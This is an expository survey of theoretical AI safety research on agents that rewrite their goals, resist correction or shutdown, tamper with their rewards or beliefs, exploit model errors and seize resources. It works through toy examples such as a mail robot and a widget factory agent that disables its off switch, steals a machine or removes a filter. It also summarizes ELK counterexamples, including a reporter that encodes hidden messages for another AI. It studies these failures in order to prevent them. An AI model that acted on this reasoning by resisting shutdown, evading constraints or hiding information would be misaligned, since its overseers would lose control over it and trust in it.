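*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of valuing the future. In its example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface, and its reward depends on making legal moves and winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 for every history.

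- The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. It submits the command, and afterwards only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back.
- The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself. It sees no difference between submitting the command and not submitting it, so it may do either.
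- The realistic agent is a current-utility agent. It judges the future by its present utility function and also foresees how its changed self would act. Its changed self would have no reason to win at chess, so it doesn't submit the command.

The mail robot example illustrates the difference. Suppose working forever is again worth 9, including 0.9 from the first delivery attempt. The robot can attempt a delivery and, in the same step, set its utility function to 1 for every history. It then has no reason to deliver anything and stands idle.

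| Type of agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | May do either |
| Current-utility | 9 | 0.9 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent's main risk is accidental damage. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer has also modified itself, and an ignorant rover would not count this as a loss. Hibbard's basic equations have the same defect because they leave out any change to the agent. The hedonistic agent is more worrying, because once its utility is always 1, it may care only about surviving to keep receiving it. Everitt and colleagues say it might instead become indifferent to being shut down, but they do not determine when each would happen.

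Everitt and colleagues' main theorem strengthens Hibbard's result. Hibbard's agent keeps its policy partly because a rule lets it change only for a strict gain, and under that rule even an ignorant agent would not modify itself. He therefore proved that one optimal policy is safe, but a designer needs to know that all of them are. Everitt and colleagues drop the rule and let a current-utility agent break ties in any way. They prove that every policy it adopts will still choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. Such an agent might rewrite its program to run faster, for example, but not in a way that makes it worse at its task.

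The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions would change it, and that neither its utility nor its predictions depend on the changes. It also rules out changes only to the utility function, not to the information that goes into it. A chess agent that judges the future by its present utility function, but values reward, could still alter the chess program to report wins. To prevent the agent from either rewriting its goal or manipulating this information, designers would need an agent that judges the future by its present utility function, and a utility function that depends on the world.

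### When changing the goal would pay

An agent may have reason to change its goal if others can read that goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It considers only which goal would lead to more paperclips, so it keeps the one it has. But it would have reason to change its goal if a more powerful machine captured it and ordered the change, provided that obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions a milder case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

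*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a more general objection, that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about rationality in general, but it doesn't affect Proposition 4. The mail robot compares 9 with 0.9 while it still has its original utility function, and by that function rewriting is the worse choice. The objection is stronger against the prediction that all capable machines will preserve their goals, since some may not evaluate the distant future this way. A robot that valued only the present step, for example, would lose nothing by the rewrite.

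### Resistance to correction

A current-utility agent also protects its utility function from changes by its designers. Suppose they told the mail robot to put letters in trays, and then realise that people want letters handed to them. If they corrected the robot, it would stop putting letters in trays. Judged by its present utility function, accepting the correction is therefore as bad as setting its utility to 1 and standing idle. Preserving a goal is an instrumental action, and an unintended one if the goal is wrong.

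*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with another version of its diamond grid, in which the reward function at first favours rocks by mistake. A user on the grid corrects the mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. The best policy depends on the type of agent:

- A standard reward maximiser makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects both.
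- A current-utility agent avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.
- An agent that plans with its present reward function as if that function would never change has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

The agent that accepts correction values the future the same way as the ignorant agent. Because it is indifferent to changes, people can correct it, but accidents can also alter it. It may waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and then pushing them out again after the correction. Which agent is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes or about being unable to make deliberate ones.

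Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015 and listed conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause this. It should build other agents only if they also obey the button, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail the condition about building other agents, and concluded that the problem was wide open.

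Simple solutions tend to break one of these conditions. If the mail robot gets a utility of 1 for every step it spends switched off, being off is worth 10 and working is worth 9, so it will press its own button. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference (2010) compensates the agent for shutdown with exactly the utility it would expect from continuing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that the agent's behavior depends on when it calculates this compensation. Suppose one route takes the robot past an operator with a button and leads to a future worth 7, while a detour leads to a future worth 9. If the robot calculates the compensation when it reaches the operator, the compensation is 7, and the robot takes the detour to avoid the button.

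*Human Control* (2023) analyses a more robust method called causal indifference. The agent scores each plan twice, once supposing that someone has told it to continue and once supposing that someone has told it to stop, and adds the two scores. In the second case, it loses a large amount k if it doesn't stop. For the mail robot, leaving its off switch alone scores 9 + 0, while disabling the switch takes a step and scores 8.1 − k. The robot can't improve its score by influencing which instruction it receives, and it has a reason to keep the switch working. But people also need to know when to use the switch, and the method assumes but doesn't guarantee that the agent will make sure they know.

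*The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises three theorems by Elliott Thornley that help to explain why the problem is hard. Agents that meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, even when they lose something by doing so, and useful traits such as patience can strengthen the incentive. For example, if the mail robot without causal indifference would lose one step of deliveries by disabling its switch and all later ones by leaving it alone, it disables the switch whenever its discount factor γ is above 0.5.

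*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies to the usual argument for expecting such resistance much as Thorstad does, arguing that survival may help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. This is a good reason not to assume that every machine will resist, but it gives designers no way to ensure that theirs won't. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem.

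An agent uncertain about its goal may accept correction as information about that goal. Dewey's agent maximises a weighted average over a pool of utility functions. Hibbard points out that this average is a single, fixed utility function, so new evidence about what people want doesn't change it. On the grid, an agent that treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended reward goes to the user as soon as possible. But if its assumptions about how people express their wishes are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

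### Arranging to be convinced

Proposition 4 leaves out the environment model, and the utility function of Hibbard's agent can change each time the agent learns a new model. Whether the agent will try to influence its own learning depends on which model it uses to evaluate possible futures.

Suppose the robot that looks after a plant is considering two programs. In one, which has a probability of 55%, the plant is dying. In the other, with 45%, it is healthy. The robot keeps only the more probable program, so it currently plans as if the plant were certainly dying. Before it next chooses a program, it can look through one of two cameras:

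- The accurate camera shows a green plant with probability 0.9 if the plant is healthy and 0.1 if it is dying.
- The tinted camera shows a green plant with probability 0.9 if the plant is healthy and 0.7 if it is dying.

A green image from either camera makes the healthy program more probable than the other program. For the tinted camera, the healthy program's weight is 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, and the other's is 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385. If the robot values the future by the model it will have then, it expects a utility of 0.1 from the accurate camera and 0.7 from the tinted one. It therefore picks the tinted camera, although it knows about the tint and neither camera affects the plant.

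The rule that a probability can't be expected to rise doesn't prevent this, because the robot discards one program and adopts another. If it kept both programs and weighted them by their probabilities, it would expect the same 45% chance of a healthy plant after either test. Hibbard's agent keeps only its best model, so it lacks this protection.

An agent that values the future by its present model has no reason to choose the tinted camera, but it may have a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose the robot can again replant, for a guaranteed utility of 0.8. Its present model predicts a 10% chance that the accurate camera will show a green image. If the robot saw one, it would adopt the healthy program and leave the plant alone, and by its present model the plant would then die, for a utility of 0. Looking first is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the robot expects more utility from replanting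 without looking.

Hibbard did not discuss these incentives in *Model-based Utility Functions*, although he wanted the agent to keep relearning its model. In his book he writes utility as u(hₘ, h), where hₘ is the history from which the agent learned its model and h is the history it is valuing. An agent that holds hₘ fixed while it considers possible futures has no reason to seek a misleading test.

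Hibbard recognises that such an agent might still "act to eliminate the utility function updates from its definition", because they conflict with its present utility function. He calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. His two-stage design lets the designers decide how much the agent learns before it starts to act. This makes the first version of its utility function more accurate but doesn't remove the inconsistency.

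His more general answer is a self-modelling agent. It scores the results of each past action with the model and human values it had just before that action. It then learns to predict these scores and takes the action with the highest predicted score. The scoring method changes as the agent learns, so Hibbard argues that the agent learns the updating process itself and has no built-in conflict with it. The agent may still have some motive to freeze its utility function, because later actions would then go on serving the model that scores the freeze, so freezing it could score well. Hibbard acknowledges that Proposition 4 doesn't cover this agent, and proposes to estimate and reduce the probability of failure instead of seeking a proof.

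### Belief-based rewards in causal diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses the same problem with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utilities it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that variable to a utility. If every path from the variable to a utility passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

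If the mail robot's utility is its sensor reading, its actions can affect its utility through the reading, so it may have a reason to tamper with it. If utility instead depends on the tray itself, the reading affects utility only through what the robot does next. The robot may then have a reason to improve the sensor, but not to falsify the reading.

Belief-based rewards depend on the agent's beliefs, and the way a model stores beliefs can change. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stayed the same, it would start to reward the opposite outcome. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its model. In the diagram, a path leads from its present action to its next model, then to its next action and the reward. The agent could also protect its goal by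 adjusting the reward function to suit each new model.

The path disappears if the agent plans as if its current model would choose all its later actions. For the plant robot, looking and not looking are then both worth 0.8, because it expects to replant no matter what the camera shows. It therefore has no reason either to block its own learning or to seek it. The paper concludes that this method can be combined with the similar one for reward functions, and that the resulting agent has no incentive to tamper with its rewards or its beliefs.

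That conclusion requires the agent's model and reward function to be private, meaning they affect the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if operators inspect the model and act on what they find. The agent could then have a reason to hold beliefs that lead the operators to act in its favour.

### Agents inside their environment

A real agent keeps its program and history in physical memory, which its environment can alter. Hibbard cites Orseau and Ring's result that an agent can't always be certain whether its environment has changed its memory. This is a serious problem for an agent that derives its model and its utility from its history, since a false history could corrupt both. He suggests storing secret keys in a small secure memory, so the agent can check the rest of its memory for changes. Protecting the secure memory would then become an instrumental action.

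Representing the agent as part of the world also makes learning harder. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that looks for programs that explain its actions and observations together. Its actions therefore count as evidence about the world, and a program that predicts them well gains weight even if it predicts observations badly.

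Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI in an environment that repeats each action back as the next observation. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will match its action. The total probability it assigns to the observations falls towards zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive level. No computer program could produce this sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own policy ever would. They consider the worst case because AIXI's choices are not computable either.

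Like AIXI, joint AIXI leaves a little probability unassigned. If it rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to hold for environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI a better approach. It gives the agent and the programs it considers access to the same special oracle, so the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, which can include agents like itself. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat the chance to improve itself repeatedly. Nobody has yet proved a counterpart of Proposition 4 for this kind of agent.

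## Matching the designers' goal to the learned model

The protection in Proposition 4 covers any utility function the agent already has, right or wrong. For Hibbard's agent, what that function refers to depends on the algorithm that matches the designers' specification to the learned model. Hibbard leaves the details to existing research on recognising people and objects from descriptions and images. But finding John Smith in a program is a different task from recognising him in a photograph. An automatic search produces the program, so its variables have no labels and may not correspond to anything people have words for.

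### A description that fits nothing, or too much

In Hibbard's first example, the agent sees s and v and has to guess r. The designers don't name r but describe it as "the environment variable that is not observed". Only r fits that description in the learned model. Hibbard acknowledges that such a description might fit no variable, or several. Small changes to his example can produce either failure.

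The description can fail to match the model even if the world stays the same. In Hibbard's environment, r only carries the value of s to v, one step at a time, so two rules that don't use r produce the same behaviour: v equals the value of s two steps earlier, and s is true if exactly one of its values two and three steps earlier was true, apart from the 1% of reversals. Hibbard's programs need r as a memory because their rules use only values from the previous step. If the rules could use earlier values, the agent could predict everything equally well with a model that has no r, and the specification would match nothing. More learning wouldn't help, because the model would already be correct.

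Suppose the sensor for v breaks. The agent sees only s, so the description fits both r and v. If the algorithm picks v, the agent can guess v correctly at every step, and it calculates a utility of 1. But r and v are equal on only three of the seven steps in the cycle, so designers who wanted r would find the agent right 43% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Relearning the model can also change which variable matches the designers' description. If someone reconnects the second sensor so that it shows r instead of v, the agent learns a new model in which v is the unobserved variable. It then switches from guessing r to guessing v, although nobody has changed the specification. This is a mistake if the designers wanted r itself rather than whatever the agent can't see, but their description fits either goal.

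A missing match is probably the safest of these failures, since designers are likely to notice an agent that has no goal. An agent with the wrong match works efficiently and reports high utility. Hibbard expects designers to avoid such problems with detailed and flexible specifications. More detail rules out false matches but makes it more likely that nothing fits, for instance after John Smith moves house and grows a beard.

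### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Designers could instead define the goal in a simple model that they understand, and have the agent translate the goal whenever it adopts a better model. De Blanc (2011) takes this approach in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its model and its old goal no longer has a clear meaning. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms.

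His method works for models with a finite number of hidden states. It looks for a map φ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The translated utility is an average over that distribution:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) U_old(s′), where the sum runs over the states s′ of the old model

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a second map in the opposite direction, and tests how well the two models can stand in for each other:

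1. Translate a state of the new model into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action.
3. Translate the result back and compare it with the new model's own prediction.

He runs the same test starting from the old model, adds similar tests for what the agent's sensors will show, and totals the errors. A program starts with random maps and gradually adjusts them to reduce the total.

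In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of the program matches each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second place to the second and the fourth to the third. It splits the middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other place has 0, as one would hope. The method also gives a sensible result for a graded goal: if the four places had utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the five would get 0, 1/3, about 1/2, 2/3 and 1.

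De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also compares states only by how they respond to actions and what the sensors show. If the plant robot's old model contains living and dead plants, and its new model adds plastic ones, the method would probably translate a plastic plant as a living one because it looks green. The robot could then satisfy its goal with a plastic plant. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the designers wanted a plant, and neither model contains that information.

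### What is true and what a person would believe

Another way to specify a goal is with labelled examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) studies this approach with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap somehow. Researchers could therefore use cases simple enough for people to label correctly to train a second part of the network, the reporter. It would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

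Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and reports that.

The two give the same answers when people judge correctly, but they disagree when a plan fools people, which is when designers most need the truth. If people mislabel some of the examples, the human simulator does better because it reproduces their mistakes.

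If the utility function relies on a human simulator, self-delusion returns. For the plant robot, looking through the uncovered camera and replanting if necessary was worth 0.876. A person with the same information as the robot would be 93% sure that the plant was alive after seeing a green image from the camera. If the robot's utility is that person's confidence, and the person doesn't notice the photograph taped over the camera, then taping it there is worth 0.931, so the robot does it. The robot's model is accurate and still gives the real plant a 60% chance of being alive, but the match has selected the person's belief about the plant instead of the plant itself.

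Christiano and colleagues considered asking a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent. The second kind of reporter could still be wrong about a trick that only a machine would find.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals and gives a counterexample to each main type. One proposal was to penalise a reporter if its answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes slightly. But a predictor might store facts as sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning. Another proposal was to reward the reporter for giving answers that are useful to a second AI. The reporter could then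 make up answers about things people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon, and use them to pass coded information to the second AI.

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can find a plausible situation where it would fail. The contest therefore doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They think such training might well produce a direct translator, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. They also admit they can't specify precisely what a correct translation would be.

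### How planning exploits errors

A maximiser tends to pick actions that its model overrates, as the plant robot did with its filter, and the risk grows with the number of plans it considers. Suppose a robot always has a good plan worth 0.9, which its model rates correctly. Among the other plans it might consider, one in a thousand is worthless but rated 1. If the robot considers ten other plans, it has a 1% chance of finding an overrated one, and its real utility averages 0.89. If it considers 1,000, the chance rises to 63% and the average falls to 0.33. With 10,000, it almost always chooses a worthless plan, while the utility it expects has risen from 0.9 to 1.

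*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general result about such errors. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. If an agent can choose any policy, including ones that change over time, then every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or every policy has the same value in the model or in reality. This result is weaker than it may sound, because the agent might never choose either of the two wrongly ordered policies. The paper also shows that if small differences in value don't matter, planning is safe up to a certain horizon.

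Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, measured the gap between a learned model and the real environment in a video game where the player dodges fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a model of the game on 10,000 rounds of random play, trained an agent entirely inside the model, and then tested it in the real game. They could adjust how random the model's predictions were:

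| Randomness setting | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest randomness settings, the agent scored almost perfectly in the model but did worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. In early experiments, the agent had found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear. At the lowest setting, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so that result shows how far the two scores can diverge but is not a clean example of an agent searching for errors. More randomness made errors harder to exploit, but too much made the game inside the model too difficult to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber add that their agent could see all of the model's hidden states, which made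 errors easier to exploit. An agent that computes its utility from hidden states has the same kind of access when it plans.

Errors in the match can have a similar effect. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a planner for simulated control tasks, such as opening a drawer, searches for actions that a network trained on preferences scores highly. As the search intensifies, the true results get worse on every task except one. With a perfect scorer, they stay the same or improve, again with one exception, so most of the decline comes from errors in the learned scorer. A scorer trained on 300 human labels fails fastest. On the drawer task, a scorer trained on artificial labels predicts sharply better results as the true results get worse.

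Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting the planner. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps the search close to actions the robot would normally take, which reduces exploitation of the model but doesn't eliminate it. *Second Thoughts* (2026) compares each new plan with repeated simulations of what the agent would have done anyway, to tell real improvement from chance. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual results differ little on the one task examined, probably because the agent plans only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step. Strong exploitation is therefore not inevitable in practice. But the agent in Hibbard's equations considers every possible action at every future step, so a designer who wanted these protections would have to give up part of Hibbard's definition.

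### Reading a capable agent's model

Hibbard's method needs a model to search, and many practical agents have no separate one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must nevertheless have learned one. Their agents pursue goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. An agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. A researcher who only watches what the agent does can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

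√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The researcher has the agent choose between two incompatible goals, and its choice reveals which one it is more likely to achieve. For example, the mail robot could choose between succeeding in more than k of its next 100 delivery attempts and succeeding in k or fewer. The value of k at which its choice changes indicates the success rate it has learned. If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.045 for goals with 101.

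The method also worked in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. An agent that optimises only for the next step doesn't need a model, and nobody can recover one from its behaviour.

The theorem gives designers a model to search, but it doesn't match their goal to anything in that model. It covers environments the agent observes completely, whereas Hibbard's proposal is most useful for things the agent can't observe. The researcher also describes every goal in terms of states that the researcher and the agent already share. And as Richens and colleagues point out, the result shows that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

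Researchers can also look inside a network by training probes, small programs that translate its internal activity into something people understand, such as the positions of pieces in a board game. Richens and colleagues warn that when people supply the labels used to train a probe, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. *Math for AI safety* describes current systems as largely illegible. Engineers can often follow a system's reasoning only by reading the text it writes as it reasons, and newer systems are increasingly able to reason without writing anything.

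Different models can also make the same predictions, as the versions of Hibbard's environment with and without r do. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies this in simulated worlds built for testing AI systems, and finds a trade-off between low memory use and interpretability. Some of its most compact models replace ordinary probabilities with numbers that can be negative. A preference for short programs might lead to a similar problem, although a short program doesn't necessarily use little memory.

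### Whether good models share their concepts

Matching would be much easier if all good models of the world contained roughly the same concepts, and there is some reason to expect that they do. An agent that knows where a letter is can predict what a camera, a set of scales and the recipient will each report, so any agent that needs to predict all three benefits from representing the letter's location. De Blanc relied on a similar idea when he argued that two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

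*Math for AI safety* discusses a mathematical version of this idea, the "natural latents" of John Wentworth and David Lorell. Roughly, a natural latent is a hidden variable that explains why separate observations are related and can be worked out from any one of them. If two models make the same predictions and their variables meet these conditions, the variables of one must translate into those of the other, even if the conditions hold only approximately.

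Hibbard's r fits this description, because it can be inferred from either s or v. The model without r can still express the same concept as "the previous value of s", although the description "not observed" no longer identifies it. Designers might therefore do better to describe a thing by the evidence it leaves than by its place in a model.

In further theoretical support, Rosas and colleagues prove that all world models an agent can calculate in real time reduce to one standard model. However, each state of that model is a set of histories that lead to the same predictions, and someone would still have to identify what represents letters and people in it. The probes that recover board positions are more direct evidence that networks can learn human concepts, but board games have exact rules and only a few kinds of object.

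Ha and Schmidhuber's game gives some evidence to the contrary. Their model often had the wrong number of monsters, yet an agent trained in it survived an average of 1,092 steps in the real game. A model can therefore be good enough to act on and still misrepresent something any human player would notice. A goal that depended on the number of monsters would have had no reliable match in the model.

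Shared concepts also wouldn't determine which concept a reporter uses. In a world with people in it, a good model will represent both where the diamond is and where people think it is. Both concepts are natural and fit the training examples. Even the right concept may have unclear boundaries. A robot and its designers could agree about every plant either had ever seen, and still disagree about whether the objects it would build are plants if its goal were to make as many "plants" as possible.

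## Whether survival and resource seeking remain

A correct match determines what the agent counts, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do to raise the count, so we need to test separately for self-preservation and resource acquisition. We can do this with a small imaginary factory where an agent can deceive itself, take things from others or resist shutdown, and calculate what it gains from each.

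### Ten steps in a widget factory

Suppose an agent runs a machine that makes one widget per step for ten steps. A counter registers the widgets, up to five per step. A reward maximiser receives the counter's readings as its reward. A model-based agent gets a utility of 1 for each widget that, according to its model, the machine has really made. For simplicity, there is no discount and the totals can exceed 1.

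The agent can spend a step rewiring the counter, which then registers five widgets per step whatever the machine does. Or it can spend a step seizing a second machine from the workshop next door and then make two widgets per step.

| Plan | Total for the reward maximiser | Total for the model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work for all ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| Rewire the counter, then work | 45 | 9 |
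| Seize the second machine, then work | 18 | 18 |

The reward maximiser rewires the counter. Language models that graded their own work in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* similarly received almost the maximum reward, with an accuracy of about 5%. The model-based agent would lose a widget by rewiring the counter, and would gain nothing even if the rewiring took no time. But it gains by seizing the second machine, because the eight extra widgets are real.

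Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operators will switch the agent off after step five. If the agent spends every step making widgets, it expects to make 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If it spends one step disabling the switch, it makes 9. The model-based agent therefore disables the switch. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, a disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective.

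The two actions also reinforce each other. An agent that seizes the machine but leaves the switch alone expects 13 widgets, while one that also disables the switch makes 16. Once the agent has the machine, disabling the switch is worth 3 widgets instead of 1.5, because the agent has more production to lose.

The agent gains nothing by seizing the machine if doing so takes five steps or more, or by disabling the switch if the chance of shutdown is 20% or less. These limits come from the probabilities in the factory and what the agent gives up to take each action. They would be the same for a reward maximiser with a counter it couldn't rewire.

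### What would remove the motives

Designers could remove both motives by changing what the utility function values. If the function subtracts more than 8 for seizing the machine, the agent gets more utility with one machine. If it subtracts more than 1.5 for disabling the switch, an agent with one machine and a 50% chance of shutdown does not disable it. Neither change affects whether the agent computes its utility from observations or from a model.

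Hibbard likewise holds that safety depends on the content of the utility function. In his book, he adds that if people prefer histories in which machines do not spy, lie or manipulate, some utility function expresses that preference. He is right that one exists, but designers still have to find it. An agent given his example specification, John Smith's health, would have reason to take a scarce drug from another patient.

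Even in the factory, choosing the right penalties is harder than the two thresholds suggest. Suppose the designers subtract 6 for seizing the machine and 2 for disabling the switch, and the chance of shutdown is 50%. These penalties deter the agent from taking either action alone, since that would get it 7, and taking neither gets it 7.5. But the agent will take both actions, because that gets it 16 − 8 = 8.

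The penalty for disabling the switch must also be large enough to deter the agent whatever it learns later. If an agent with one machine becomes certain that it will be shut down, it expects 5 widgets if it does nothing and 9 if it disables the switch, so the penalty must now exceed 4. With a penalty of 2, the agent would leave the switch alone until it learned that someone was about to use it.

A limit on the goal can fail in a similar way. If the utility function counts no more than ten widgets, an agent that faces no risk of shutdown has no use for a second machine. With a 50% chance of shutdown, working normally has an expected utility of 7.5. Disabling the switch or seizing the second machine alone raises this to 9, and doing both guarantees all ten, so the agent seizes the machine as insurance.

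An enormous penalty for breaching an agent's protected core can backfire. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) illustrates this with an agent that gets reward for producing cars and could inject false data into the cable from its production sensor. The design caps the reward available from that sensor and makes the penalty large enough to cancel the most the agent could gain from a breach. If the penalty were huge, a capable agent would stop making cars and devote all its resources to protecting the core from natural disasters and human attackers.

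The same could happen in the factory if the penalty applied whenever anyone stole the second machine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thief will take it unless the agent spends a step locking it up. With a penalty of 9, the agent doesn't steal the machine but ignores the thief. With a penalty above 10, it locks the machine up. With a penalty of 1,000, it would do so even if the chance of theft were slightly above 0.1%. Penalising only the agent's own thefts avoids this, but the designers would then have to specify whether paying a thief counts as one.

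A rule outside the utility function gives weaker protection than a penalty inside it. Hibbard points out that an agent that maximises utility subject to constraints will choose actions that remove them. If a filter blocks the command to seize the machine, the agent can remove the filter in one step, seize the machine in another, and still make 16 widgets. A current-utility agent has no such reason to remove a penalty from its utility function, because it would judge the resulting theft by its current function, which still contains the penalty.

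Hibbard's remedy does help make penalties effective. If operators deduct two from the counter whenever a reward maximiser disables its switch, a counter it has rewired will still register five per step despite the deduction. The model-based agent can't avoid the penalty this way, because its model includes what it did to the switch.

### The value of being switched off

The survival motive depends on how the agent values shutdown compared with continued operation. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies agents whose models leave some probability unassigned, and interprets the missing probability as the probability of death. It proves that such an agent acts as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even if nobody programmed that number. An agent that knows its environment and can receive only positive rewards therefore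 avoids certain death. If all its rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever it can.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does. Suppose the factory's designers subtract 2 from the utility of each step, so a step with a widget is worth −1 and a step without one is worth −2. If being off is still worth 0, working normally has an expected value of −7.5 and disabling the switch is worth −11, so the agent leaves the switch alone and prefers to be shut down. If the designers also subtract 2 for each step the agent spends switched off, the values are −12.5 and −11, and it disables the switch again. Hibbard's utilities run from 0 to 1, so his agent would never prefer death to staying on if death counted as 0.

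Hutter made a similar point about a robot controlled by AIXI. He thought it would probably kill itself if its upbringing led it to expect maximal reward forever after death, and probably would not if it expected minimal reward.

A model-based utility function can also value what happens after the agent is shut down, which a reward signal can't do. Hibbard's formula averages over state sequences that end at the same step as the history, so designers would have to extend it to later states. Suppose a robot looks after a plant that will live for ten more steps without care, and the operators will switch the robot off after five. If the robot counts the plant only while it is running, shutdown reduces its total from 10 to 5. If it also counts the plant's later states, the total is 10 either way and it has no reason to resist.

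Whether an agent tries to survive also depends on how much danger it thinks it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI follows a course of action, its estimate of the risk of dying on that course falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. This happens because AIXI learns only from histories in which it survived. It may still expect death from actions it hasn't tried.

Suppose the factory agent initially considers a 50% risk of shutdown and no risk equally likely. Its estimate of the risk is then 25%, so it would disable the switch. If it first survives one shift during which it can't reach the switch, its estimate falls to about 17%, which is too low to justify losing a step to disable it. An agent may therefore leave its switch alone because it doesn't expect shutdown, rather than because it accepts it.

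### Why Hibbard's examples could not test this

Hibbard's two demonstrations that model-based agents avoid self-delusion don't show whether such agents also seek survival or resources. To keep the mathematics simple, Hibbard made the environment's variables independent of the agent's actions. The agent can guess a variable's value and overwrite its own observations, but it can't change the variable, acquire anything, or be switched off.

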